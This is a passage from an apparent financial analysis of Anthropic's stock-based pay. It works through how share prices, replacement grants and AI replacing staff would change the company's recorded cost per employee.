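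If AI mainly replaced junior or lower-paid employees, Anthropic's average cost per person would rise even as its total spending on staff fell. The smaller share of junior positions in Anthropic's technical hiring suggests this might happen. If AI began to replace senior researchers, both the total and the average would fall.

Anthropic now values new awards at the market price. An engineer who joined in May 2026 with $2 million of stock received about 34,000 shares. At the closing price on 20 November, the same number would cost $3.0 million, or $62,500 a month instead of $41,700. Anthropic can avoid that increase by granting fewer shares, as long as rivals don't offer more.

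A falling share price could also raise the recorded cost per person. If the price halved soon after an engineer was granted $2 million of stock, Anthropic might have to grant another $1 million to keep them from leaving. That would add about $20,800 a month for four years, and the expense for the original award would not change.

Over a longer period, replacing old awards will raise the cost per person the most. At the IPO price, the engineer hired in September 2025 receives stock worth $266,000 a month, but Anthropic records a cost of $41,700. The award runs out in September 2029. If Anthropic then replaced only a third of that monthly value at market prices, the recorded cost of the engineer's stock would more than double, to about $89,000 a month. Employees hired in 2024 hold even cheaper awards, which run out in 2028 on a four-year schedule.
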